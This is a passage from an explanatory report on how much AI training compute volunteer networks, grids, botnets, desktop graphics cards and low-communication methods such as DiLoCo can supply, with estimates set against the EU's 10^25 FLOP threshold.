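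Zimmerman and colleagues estimated the project's total speed by counting the devices and multiplying by an assumed speed for each. They deliberately chose low speeds, and their figure for a GPU was about a third of what a good gaming card from 2014 could do. Nobody measured the total directly. Volunteers could turn their computers off at any time, and a computer contacted the project only when it started and finished a piece of work, which took from tens of minutes to a few days.

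### Why simulation FLOP are not training FLOP

All three totals also include a conversion that makes little sense for neural networks. Some GPUs can calculate an exponential in one operation, while an ordinary processor needs about 20. To compare the two fairly, Folding@home counts such a calculation as 20 operations even when a GPU does it in one, according to *FLOPS*, the project's page of questions and answers on its statistics. Exponentials and similar functions are fairly rare in the simulations, but the conversion still roughly doubles the total. Without it, the March figure falls from 1.55 × 10¹⁸ to 0.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The same adjustment lowers the estimate by Zimmerman and colleagues to about 0.5 × 10¹⁸.

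Each multiplication or addition in training counts as one operation under either system, so the lower, unconverted figures are the better guide to how much training arithmetic the volunteers' hardware could do. They are still rough, because the scientists assumed low speeds and because GPUs do some kinds of arithmetic much faster than others.

None of these figures accounts for time spent waiting for data. Folding@home's computers worked independently, but in a training run over home connections they would have spent most of their time waiting.

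### What stopped volunteers from training large networks

For most of this period, researchers had little reason to train a single neural network across many scattered computers. In 2012 they could train a leading image-recognition network on gaming cards, and the first language models with more than a billion parameters appeared only at the end of the 2010s. A scientist who wanted to train many small networks with different settings could have used BOINC without much trouble, since each network would have been an independent job.

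A large network would not have fitted on a typical volunteer's machine. The average device in Anderson's figures had 11.4 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 700 million parameters, less than half the size of GPT-2, leaving no memory for activations or the owner's programs. At least 15 such computers would have had to share each copy of the 10-billion-parameter model.

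Those 15 computers would all have to be on at the same time. Anderson reports that volunteers' desktops were available about 60 percent of the time. If each were available independently of the others, all 15 would be available together for about one hour in every 2,000. This is a simplification, because many people use their computers at the same times of day, and software could replace a missing machine with a spare. BOINC, which was not built to make such replacements, waits for the job's deadline, perhaps for weeks, and then sends the job to someone else. In ordinary training, the other 14 computers would be idle in the meantime.

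BOINC also did not connect volunteers' computers directly to each other. Home computers are often behind firewalls that block incoming connections, so in BOINC they always start the connection themselves, and only to a server. To train a shared model this way, every volunteer would have to send gradients to the server and download the average. With 1,000 volunteers and the example model's 40 GB gradient, the server would receive 40,000 GB at every step and send out the same amount. The typical BOINC project ran on a few server computers with a part-time administrator.

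Anderson wrote that volunteer computing was less suited to jobs with extreme memory requirements or a very high ratio of communication to computing. Projects in which volunteers train a large neural network together started only around 2020, with new methods and software.

### Institutional grids

Grid computing avoids some of these difficulties because the owners know each other. Ian Foster and Carl Kesselman, the computer scientists most associated with the idea, set it out in a book they edited in 1998. They compared it to the electricity grid because a researcher should be able to draw computing power from a shared network without knowing which machine supplies it.

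Much of the work went into agreements between institutions. A university that joins a grid still owns its computers and decides who may use them and for how long. Grid software has to confirm the identity of users from other institutions, apply each site's rules, move data to where it is needed and queue the jobs.

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider produces far more data than CERN can process alone, so CERN sends copies to large national computing centres. Universities and research institutes use the data for their own analyses and run simulations to compare with it. Well over a hundred sites in about 40 countries take part. The work divides easily because physicists can process each collision independently of the others.

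According to Anderson, volunteers' computers differ from a grid's because they are anonymous and untrusted, vary more, and come and go all the time. A grid has professional staff and usually much faster connections, so it was a better candidate for training neural networks than a volunteer project. However, grid software mostly handled long queues of separate jobs from many users. Training one model across several sites would have meant reserving machines at all of them for the same weeks and keeping them synchronised over long-distance lines. A researcher with access to a large site could more easily train the model there, on one cluster with a fast local network.

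Grids and volunteer projects overlapped. Developers at CERN helped create software that lets BOINC run a program inside a virtual machine, an imitation of a complete computer. Scientists could then write a program for Linux, as physicists commonly do, and run it unchanged on volunteers' Windows PCs.

### Botnets and hijacked GPUs

The largest botnets have contained millions of machines, but the published sizes are uncertain because investigators often count internet addresses. One computer may use several addresses over time, and several computers in an office may share one.

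Most uses of a botnet need very little computation, such as sending spam, flooding websites with traffic, stealing passwords, generating false clicks on advertisements or selling access to the machines' internet connections. The main exception is cryptocurrency mining. A mining computer makes guesses until one passes a mathematical test, and no guess depends on any other. The machines exchange only tiny messages, and if one disappears, the operator loses only the guesses it would have made. Some currencies, such as Monero, favour ordinary processors, so even an office PC can earn its hijacker a little money. Criminals have also taken over servers with powerful GPUs, including rented cloud machines, and have often used them for mining too.

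No botnet is well known for having trained a neural network, but this is weak evidence that none has, because an operator would have no reason to publicise it. Training a small neural network would not require a botnet, since one stolen gaming PC could do it.

A botnet of a million computers with the average processor speed in Anderson's figures would have 1.65 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s without using their GPUs. In theory, it could do the arithmetic for INTELLECT-1 in about six weeks, so processing speed would not be the main obstacle. But it would be as short of memory and bandwidth as a volunteer network, and its machines would be even less reliable because their owners would remove the software as soon as they found it. Training would make the software easier to find because it would fill the computer's memory and use the upload connection for hours at a time. Volunteers, by contrast, expect some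 of this load and can limit it.

Hijacked GPU servers are more suitable for training. A single server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, four times what the 10-billion-parameter model needs before activations, and its GPUs exchange data over fast internal links. To pre-train a large model, though, an intruder would have to keep many such servers fully occupied for weeks or months without the owner or the cloud company noticing the load or the bill. Fine-tuning is more realistic. It took about 16 hours on one desktop card in the earlier example, so an intruder could finish it overnight on a hijacked server.

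## Training on desktop graphics cards, from 2009

While volunteers were lending their computers to scientists, machine-learning researchers found that a single PC could supply much of the computing power they needed. Graphics cards built for video games trained neural networks many times faster than ordinary processors. For a few years, a researcher with one or two of these cards could compete with the best-equipped laboratories. After that, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew far faster than the speed of the cards.

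### Moving the calculation onto the card

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng compared a dual-core processor with the GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores and 1 GB of memory. They trained deep belief networks, an early kind of neural network that learns patterns in unlabelled data one layer at a time. The training data were small patches cut from photographs of natural scenes.

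The largest layer in Raina and colleagues' main test had 45 million parameters. The processor took almost 35 hours to work through a million examples, while the graphics card took 29 minutes, making it about 73 times faster. On the smallest layer the card was only 13 times faster, because small matrices leave many of its cores idle. For a complete four-layer network of about 100 million parameters, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. The earlier deep belief networks they listed had fewer than 4 million parameters.

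The processor had only two cores, but the comparison was otherwise fair to it because the researchers used the faster of two highly optimised mathematics libraries.

When the researchers multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card, the job took 20 milliseconds. Only half a percent of that time was spent on arithmetic, and the rest went on moving numbers between the computer's main memory and the card. To reduce these transfers, they kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. This meant the network had to fit in the card's memory.

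### AlexNet

Memory was the main limit on the network later known as AlexNet, which made GPU training famous. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. In that year's ImageNet competition, a variant of it left the right category out of its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-best entry.

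The researchers trained the network in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Erdil and Besiroglu give a price of around $300 for this card, so two would have cost about $600.

Each card had 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the artificial neurons on each card. To limit traffic between the cards, they let them exchange results only at certain layers. For example, neurons in the third layer took input from both cards, while those in the fourth took input only from their own card. The two-card network had an error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many neurons in most layers. The researchers expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

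Training AlexNet took less than about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is what two GTX 580s would perform in six days at peak speed. In theory, one RTX 5090 could do the same arithmetic in under five hours.

### Three machines in place of a thousand

In 2012 Google researchers trained a network of more than a billion parameters on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores, rather than on graphics cards. Some of its neurons learned to respond to human faces, even though the training images were unlabelled.

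Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, reproduced this result with three machines. ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing.) Five of the six researchers were at Stanford and one was at Nvidia. Each machine had four GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 GB of memory each. The researchers trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters on 10 million YouTube thumbnails in a couple of days. Its best face-detecting neuron distinguished faces from other images with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for guessing.

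The machines were cheap, but an ordinary office network was too slow to connect them for training. Coates and colleagues considered data parallelism for a neural network with 250 million parameters, which take up 1 GB. A card could calculate a gradient in milliseconds per image, but copying the gradient to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. They instead bought InfiniBand equipment, which carried 56 gigabits per second, and divided the neural network among the GPUs rather than the data. Each GPU handled one region of the image and fetched the values it lacked from the GPUs handling other regions, much as the PCs in a Beowulf cluster did in a weather simulation.

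The researchers also trained a network of 11.2 billion parameters on 16 machines in about three days, but they did not yet know how to use a network that large well. It did worse than the smaller one, scoring 86.5 percent on faces and 69 percent on cats, where the smaller network had scored 73 percent on cats.

This network was less like today's models than its parameter count suggests. Its 64 cards could perform at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three days. Training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter language model from 2024, took roughly 3,600 times as much computation because it was trained on far more data.

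### How the largest runs outgrew the desktop

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024. Fourfold annual growth amounts to a millionfold increase in ten years. Gaming cards improved much more slowly. The RTX 5090 of 2025 is about 66 times as fast as the GTX 580 of 2010 at 32-bit precision, or roughly 35 percent faster each year, and has about 11 times the memory. Someone who bought the best gaming card in every generation therefore fell further behind frontier training compute each year.

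Companies made up the difference by buying more chips and using them for longer. According to Epoch AI, training the original transformer in 2017 took 12 hours on 8 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B took more than 20 million GPU-hours on faster chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems to explain the growth in computing power. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew by 60 percent a year. The largest training runs also became 40 percent longer each year.

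| System | Date | Computing hardware | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | January 2019 | 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips | 13 MW | About $200 million |
| Colossus, xAI | March 2025 | 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | About 300 MW | About $7 billion |
| New Carlisle, Amazon (for Anthropic) | 2026 | About 690,000 H100-equivalents in March | About 1,040 MW in November | Not stated |

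An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware needed to match the peak speed of one H100. The first two rows come from Pilz and colleagues. The third comes from Epoch AI, with its power figure taken from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That figure excludes the cooling system, which the other two include, so power increased somewhat more than the table shows. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

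Growth has been even faster recently. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 in May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus was the largest. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company is still extending, will cost about $58 billion.

Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required, because companies also use them for experiments and for serving customers. The size of a company's biggest cluster therefore overstates its lead over a desktop owner in any single run.

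Universities and governments also fell behind. In 2019, they owned about 60 percent of the computing power in the dataset, and the leading system, Summit, was a government machine for scientific research. By 2025, their share was about 15 percent. Their true share may be lower still, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers and companies disclose less than governments do.

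### Sixteen million gaming cards

Erdil and Besiroglu's simulated run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 16 million GTX 580s would have placed heavy demands on the network. The best plan in the simulation used 1,024 copies of the model, each split into 32 pipeline stages, with tensor parallelism spreading each stage over 512 cards. Tensor-parallel traffic normally stays inside one machine, but here it would have run between 64 machines, over a network that gave each card 1 GB per second.

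Several of the inputs, including the network delays, were guesses. The cards would have cost $5 billion, more than ten times the roughly $400 million that Erdil and Besiroglu give for the GPUs in GPT-4's cluster. At about 240 watts each, 16 million GTX 580s would have drawn nearly 4 gigawatts, almost four times the power of New Carlisle. Anyone training a model this way would still have needed a data centre, and a bigger one than they would have needed with specialised chips.

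### Cards, memory and prices in 2026

Two Nvidia cards are the obvious choices for a desktop GPU cluster in late 2026. The RTX 5090, the top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card, has 96 GB.

The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation card have become much more expensive because AI data centres are buying so many memory chips that too few are left for other products. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026) found no American listing below $3,899. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* reports that the workstation card rose from roughly $8,000 to $13,250. In Europe, heise online's *Graphics card prices skyrocket, GeForce RTX 5070 Ti disappears* reports that the price of the RTX 5090 has risen by more than 50 percent since the summer of 2025.

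Buyers also had trouble finding the card at any price. Windows Central found none in stock at Best Buy and mostly third-party sellers elsewhere. It had earlier covered rumours that Nvidia would cut production of gaming cards by up to 40 percent. One customer ordered an Asus version through Nvidia's marketplace for $4,429, but the order fell through because Asus would no longer supply the card at that price. The Next Web later saw the same card at $4,982.

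Another option is a small computer built for AI work, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, which went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999. Its processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090 has, but the Spark reads its memory at less than a sixth of the speed. It can therefore hold a large model but is slow to train one.

Software can also move part of a training job into the computer's ordinary memory, which allows a larger model but slows training. Gizmodo reports that the shortage has also driven up the price of ordinary memory and storage, which makes this workaround more expensive.

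### What eight cards can train

Eight RTX 5090s are about as many as one person could reasonably run at home. They cost at least $31,000, not including the rest of the computer. Each draws up to 575 watts, so together they can draw 4.6 kilowatts, more than an ordinary American wall circuit can supply. Coates and colleagues stopped at four cards per machine partly because of power and cooling, which are still problems.

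Estimating what the cards can train starts with their speed. The RTX 5090 peaks at about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision usual in training, and at 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. A reasonable working figure is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, halfway between the two. NVIDIA advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, sixteen times the 16-bit peak, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many of them.

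Pilz and colleagues assume that large runs achieve 40 percent of their chips' peak speed on average, and a careful desktop owner might do about as well. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, eight cards then perform:

8 × 1.6 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 2,000 times less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The factor is about 1,700 with the 16-bit peak speed and about 3,500 with the 32-bit peak, so the choice of speed hardly affects the conclusion. Eight cards would need about 600 years to reach the threshold. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 18,000 cards, costing about $70 million, and a building with 10 megawatts of power. The only way to avoid the building would be to pool cards in thousands of homes over the internet, which is a much harder engineering problem.

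The same total of 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP also determines the largest model worth training from scratch. Epoch AI uses the Chinchilla scaling law, under which the best use of a given amount of compute is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C ≈ 6 × N × D gives C ≈ 120N², so the total is enough to train a model of about 6 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, this model takes up 96 GB of the cards' combined 256 GB. The cards could hold up to 16 billion parameters, not counting activations, so compute limits the model's size more than memory does.

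The connections between the cards slow training only slightly. With batches of 4 million tokens, each training step takes nearly five minutes of calculation. The model's gradient is 24 GB at 32 bits per parameter, and each card sends about 42 GB to average it with the others. Even at 10 GB per second, well below what the slots on a good motherboard allow, that takes about four seconds. Dividing the model among the cards adds more traffic, which the motherboard can usually carry too. Over the home connection from the earlier examples, the same exchange would take more than an hour and a half.

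A 6-billion-parameter model is a respectable result for one person. The same cards could train a model the size of GPT-2, a leading language model in 2019, on 100 billion tokens in about three weeks. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It would not fit in the eight cards' memory, and even if it did, they would take about 20 years to train it.

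Running the cards at full power for 100 days uses about 11,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, close to Pilz and colleagues' figure for an average American household's annual use. Together the eight cards are about as fast as 1.3 H100s. At a few dollars per H100-hour, the same computation would cost around $10,000 on a rented machine, a third of the price of the cards. Renting is therefore cheaper for a single run, but owning the hardware makes sense for somebody who will use it for years or wants privacy.

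### What eight cards can fine-tune

Memory limits fine-tuning more than arithmetic does. The most popular way to save memory is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

A typical table of weights in a large model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, one 8,192 rows by 16 columns and the other 16 rows by 8,192 columns. Together, the thin tables contain 262,144 numbers, 256 times fewer. Training requires gradients and Adam's running averages only for the thin tables, so nearly all the memory is used to store the frozen weights, at two bytes each. A variant called QLoRA rounds the frozen weights to 4 bits, or half a byte. Its developers used it in 2023 to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB card.

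The table gives the largest model, in billions of parameters, that would fill each set of cards. Activations and other overheads lower all these limits, often by a quarter or more.

| Method | Bytes per parameter | One RTX 5090 (32 GB) | Eight RTX 5090s (256 GB) | Eight RTX PRO 6000s (768 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing every parameter | 16 | 2 | 16 | 48 |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | About 2 | 16 | 128 | 384 |
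| LoRA, 4-bit weights | About 0.5 | 64 | 512 | About 1,500 |

Llama 3.1 405B is near the limit for eight RTX 5090s. Its weights take up about 203 GB at 4 bits each, which leaves less than 7 GB per card for everything else. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about five and a half days. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336 GB, which is too much for eight RTX 5090s but fits on eight of the workstation cards. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025 with about a trillion parameters, also fits on eight workstation cards. They cost $106,000 in total, which is a lot for a hobbyist, but a small company or a university department could afford it.

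A desktop owner can therefore modify models about 70 times larger than the largest one worth training from scratch on the same eight gaming cards. Because LoRA makes only a small addition to frozen weights, it is better suited to changing a model's style, behaviour or skill at a particular task than to teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

### Better algorithms and downloaded models

The European threshold is 2,000 times the compute of eight cards, but the same amount of compute produces better models every year. A common estimate is that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A factor of 2,000 is about eleven halvings, so at that rate, in a little over seven years, eight of today's cards could reach the performance that now requires 10²⁵ FLOP. Faster cards would shorten that time.

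This extrapolation is rough because the rate is uncertain and techniques developed for very large runs may help small ones less. The companies with the largest clusters also use the better algorithms, often before anyone else knows about them. Algorithmic progress therefore brings a fixed level of ability within reach of a desktop without bringing the desktop any closer to the frontier.

Downloaded models make a much bigger difference, and they do so immediately. Epoch AI found that a person with one RTX 5090 could run open models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the real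 lag may be somewhat longer. Its data end in August 2025.

In a more recent talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), company founder Ahmad Osman guessed that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open model, by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. He calls this forecast conservative, but it would mean a longer delay than Epoch AI measured.

People can run these models at home only because somebody else trained them in a data centre. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Eight RTX 5090s would need about 45 years to do that much computation, although the finished model fits on one of them. Companies often train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because the extra training improves a model without making it larger.

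Fine-tuning can improve such a model considerably. Epoch AI's data include s1-32B, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on only 1,000 worked examples, in less than half an hour on 16 H100s. The original model scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, and s1-32B scored 59.6 percent. Some of the gain came from making the model reason for longer before it answered. The examples came from a Google model, so the project depended on Google's data centres as well as Alibaba's, which produced the original weights.

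The eight cards are too slow to create a frontier model, but they are still relevant to a government that watches large training runs because their owner can use them to modify an existing one. Which models the owner can modify depends mostly on which weights companies publish. Even if a company stops releasing new models, it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

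## Training methods for slow connections, 2018–2026

Eight graphics cards in one computer can average a gradient in about four seconds. Over the internet, the exchange can take far longer than the calculation, and the delay grows with the model. Epoch AI worked out how long home computers would need to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, by ordinary data parallelism. At each update, every computer sends and receives 32 bits per parameter at 60 megabits per second:

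2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

Training DeepSeek on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of 63 million, takes about 235,000 updates. At 8 days per update, home computers would spend about 5,000 years just sending and receiving data, and faster graphics cards would not shorten that. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that home computers could synchronise within ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, less than half as many as GPT-2.

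Since 2018, researchers have reduced the delay caused by slow connections by having machines synchronise less often and send less data each time. They have also found ways to divide a model among computers that are each too small to hold all of it.

### Averaging once in a while

Ordinary training is a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random sample of the data. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) analysed a version for several machines. The machines start from the same parameters, and each takes H steps on its own data without contacting the others. Then they average their parameters and continue from the average. With H = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism.

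The copies start every round from the same point and have only H steps to drift apart, unlike models trained separately. Stich's upper limit on the average squared distance between the copies and their mean grows with H², so doubling H can quadruple the limit.

Stich proved that K machines can be K times as fast as one if H stays below some multiple of √(T/K), where T is the number of steps. For a million steps on four machines, √(T/K) is 500. But the proof covers only problems whose error surface is a single smooth bowl, and a neural network's has many valleys. Another proof he cites allows for valleys, but it limits H to some multiple of T^¼ ÷ K^¾, which is about 11 in the same example. Neither proof gives the size of the multiple, so only experiments could show how large H can be in practice.

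Occasional averaging is older than Stich's paper. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1993. It is also the basis of federated learning, in which phones and other consumer devices train a shared model on data that stay on the devices. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes federated learning as the direct ancestor of DiLoCo, the method behind most recent work on slow connections.

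### DiLoCo

DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it at Google DeepMind for separate groups of machines with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group trains a replica, which is a full copy of the model. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Every group copies the shared model.
2. Each group takes H inner steps on its own part of the data, using AdamW, a common version of Adam.
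3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. An outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, and the groups return to step 1.

If θ is the shared model, θₘ is replica m after its inner steps and M is the number of replicas, then:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

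new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new model would be the average of the replicas, as in local SGD. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. The shared model therefore moves further in directions that recur.

An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, since both contain one number per parameter. But the groups exchange it only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. With H = 500, the 671-billion-parameter model would need about 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the time would fall from 5,000 years to about 10.

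The main test of DiLoCo began with 24,000 steps of conventional training on a model of 150 million parameters. Eight replicas then trained for another 64,000 steps, synchronising every 500. The table compares the result with those of other training methods from the same starting point. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Method | Exchanges between groups | Relative time | Relative computation | Perplexity |
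|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | None | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | Every step | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | Every 500 steps | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One group, 8 times as many steps | None | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo slightly outperformed data parallelism with the same computation and 500 times less traffic. It also worked when each group had a different kind of text, and starting from random parameters raised the perplexity by only 0.1. However, synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the perplexity by 2.9 percent.

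These models were small, with at most 400 million parameters. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, reproduced the method in open-source software and applied it to models with more than a billion parameters. They trained one model across three countries on two continents, and the hardware spent 90 to 95 percent of its time computing.

Larger models still need better connections than most homes have. Charles and colleagues simulated a 671-billion-parameter model on hardware that takes 20 seconds per step. To spend half its time computing, each site would need about 324 gigabits per second with data parallelism, and 1.7 with DiLoCo at H = 300. DiLoCo reduces the requirement almost 200-fold, but 1.7 gigabits per second is still nearly 30 times a typical home's upload speed. Slower hardware would need less bandwidth, because each step would leave more time for sending.

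### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also compress what they send. The simplest way is to use fewer bits for each number, which engineers call quantisation. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic to an eighth and would shorten the exchanges for the 671-billion-parameter model from 10 years to about 16 months.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent each number in four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so every value was a positive or negative power of two. The receiving machines added these values at 32-bit precision. This crude rounding did no measurable harm, even in models with a billion parameters.

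Another way to send less data is sparsification, which means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, sparsification did significantly worse than using fewer bits per number, especially when the machines chose the numbers at random.

Error feedback reduces the damage from both kinds of compression. A machine stores the difference between the update it calculated and the one it sent, and adds it to the next update. Suppose a parameter should change by 0.3 in every round, but the machine sends only changes of at least 1. The parameter would never change without error feedback, but with it the machine sends a change of 1.2 in the fourth round. Delayed updates are less accurate, but the machine eventually sends small changes that keep going in the same direction.

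SparseLoCo, which is derived from DiLoCo, combines quantisation, sparsification and error feedback, according to *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026). Other systems replace a large matrix of changes with the product of two smaller ones, much as LoRA does for fine-tuning. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) combines this kind of compression with Streaming DiLoCo.

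INTELLECT-1's trainers used DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimated that using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers would, in theory, have allowed a model eight times as large with the same traffic. The Chinchilla rule also calls for eight times as much data, so training that model would take 64 times the compute. Epoch AI warns that many of these methods are untested at scale or in combination.

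### Sending while computing

The original DiLoCo reduced the total traffic but not the peak. The connection was idle for hundreds of steps and then carried the whole model while every machine waited. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers and synchronising them at different times. With two fragments, each synchronised every 100 steps, the machines might exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Dividing a 24-layer model into three-layer fragments lowers the peak by a factor of eight.

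The machines also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the shared version arrives, each machine has already changed its own version, so it combines the two:

new fragment = α × local fragment + (1 − α) × shared fragment

With α = 0.5, this is a simple average. Delays of up to ten steps raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by less than 0.2 percent. Douillard and colleagues recommend a limit of five steps because longer delays save little more time.

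The Streaming DiLoCo paper tested the complete method on a one-billion-parameter model, trained on up to 250 billion tokens. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, while Streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss with about 11 terabytes. Synchronising every 100 steps accounts for most of this 400-fold reduction, and sending 4-bit numbers accounts for the rest. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, data parallelism would have taken an estimated 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo less than 9.

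This test is weaker evidence for home computers than its 400-fold figure makes it seem, because it used only two replicas, each on a group of closely connected chips. In DiLoCo, each group also stores the last shared model and the outer optimiser's momentum, so the parameters and optimiser take up about two-thirds more memory than in data parallelism. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the computer's ordinary memory and move it to the chip one fragment at a time.

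### Failures and mixed chips

Both versions of DiLoCo still make every group wait for the slowest at each synchronisation. Google researchers removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each group trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due for synchronisation, the syncer needs replies from only a minimum number of groups, which can be one. It waits a little longer for others if there is time, then averages the fragments it has received and sends out the result. Groups that have processed more data since their last update get more weight in the average. The syncer leaves out a failed group, which can later rejoin by copying the current model from another group.

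The researchers simulated the failures of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds somewhere in the system. Ordinary data parallelism did useful work 27 percent of the time. A version that could continue with fewer chips reached 58 percent, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups reached 88 percent. The actual training used only about a thousand chips, with the simulated failures imposed on it. A 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on standard tests whether it was trained with data parallelism or Decoupled DiLoCo.

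Another experiment mixed two types of Google's TPU chips. The slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest even before the researchers added further variation.

| Rule for the syncer | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after one reply | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one reply, with a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

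Without the extra wait, the syncer usually had a fragment from only one group, so there was little to average and the model got worse. Waiting briefly fixed this without leaving any chips idle.

A company could use this method to combine old and new chips, or to borrow capacity that is idle only at night. In a simulation of this daily cycle, extra groups that joined and left shortened a training run by up to 38 percent. Scattered volunteers have similar problems with mixed hardware and dropouts, but the experiments covered at most 16 groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google also owned all the machines, so the syncer did not need to check for false updates.

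### Computers too small for the model

DiLoCo requires every group to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 10,700 GB, the combined memory of 336 RTX 5090s. People with one or two cards each would have to split the model across their cards using pipeline parallelism.

Infrequent synchronisation doesn't solve the bandwidth problem in a pipeline. A machine that holds layers 5 to 8 can't start on a piece of text until it receives the activations from layer 4, so the machine that holds layer 4 can't wait 500 steps to send them. Fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't help either. As *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* points out, it reduces the number of parameters to train, but the full activations still have to cross every boundary between machines.

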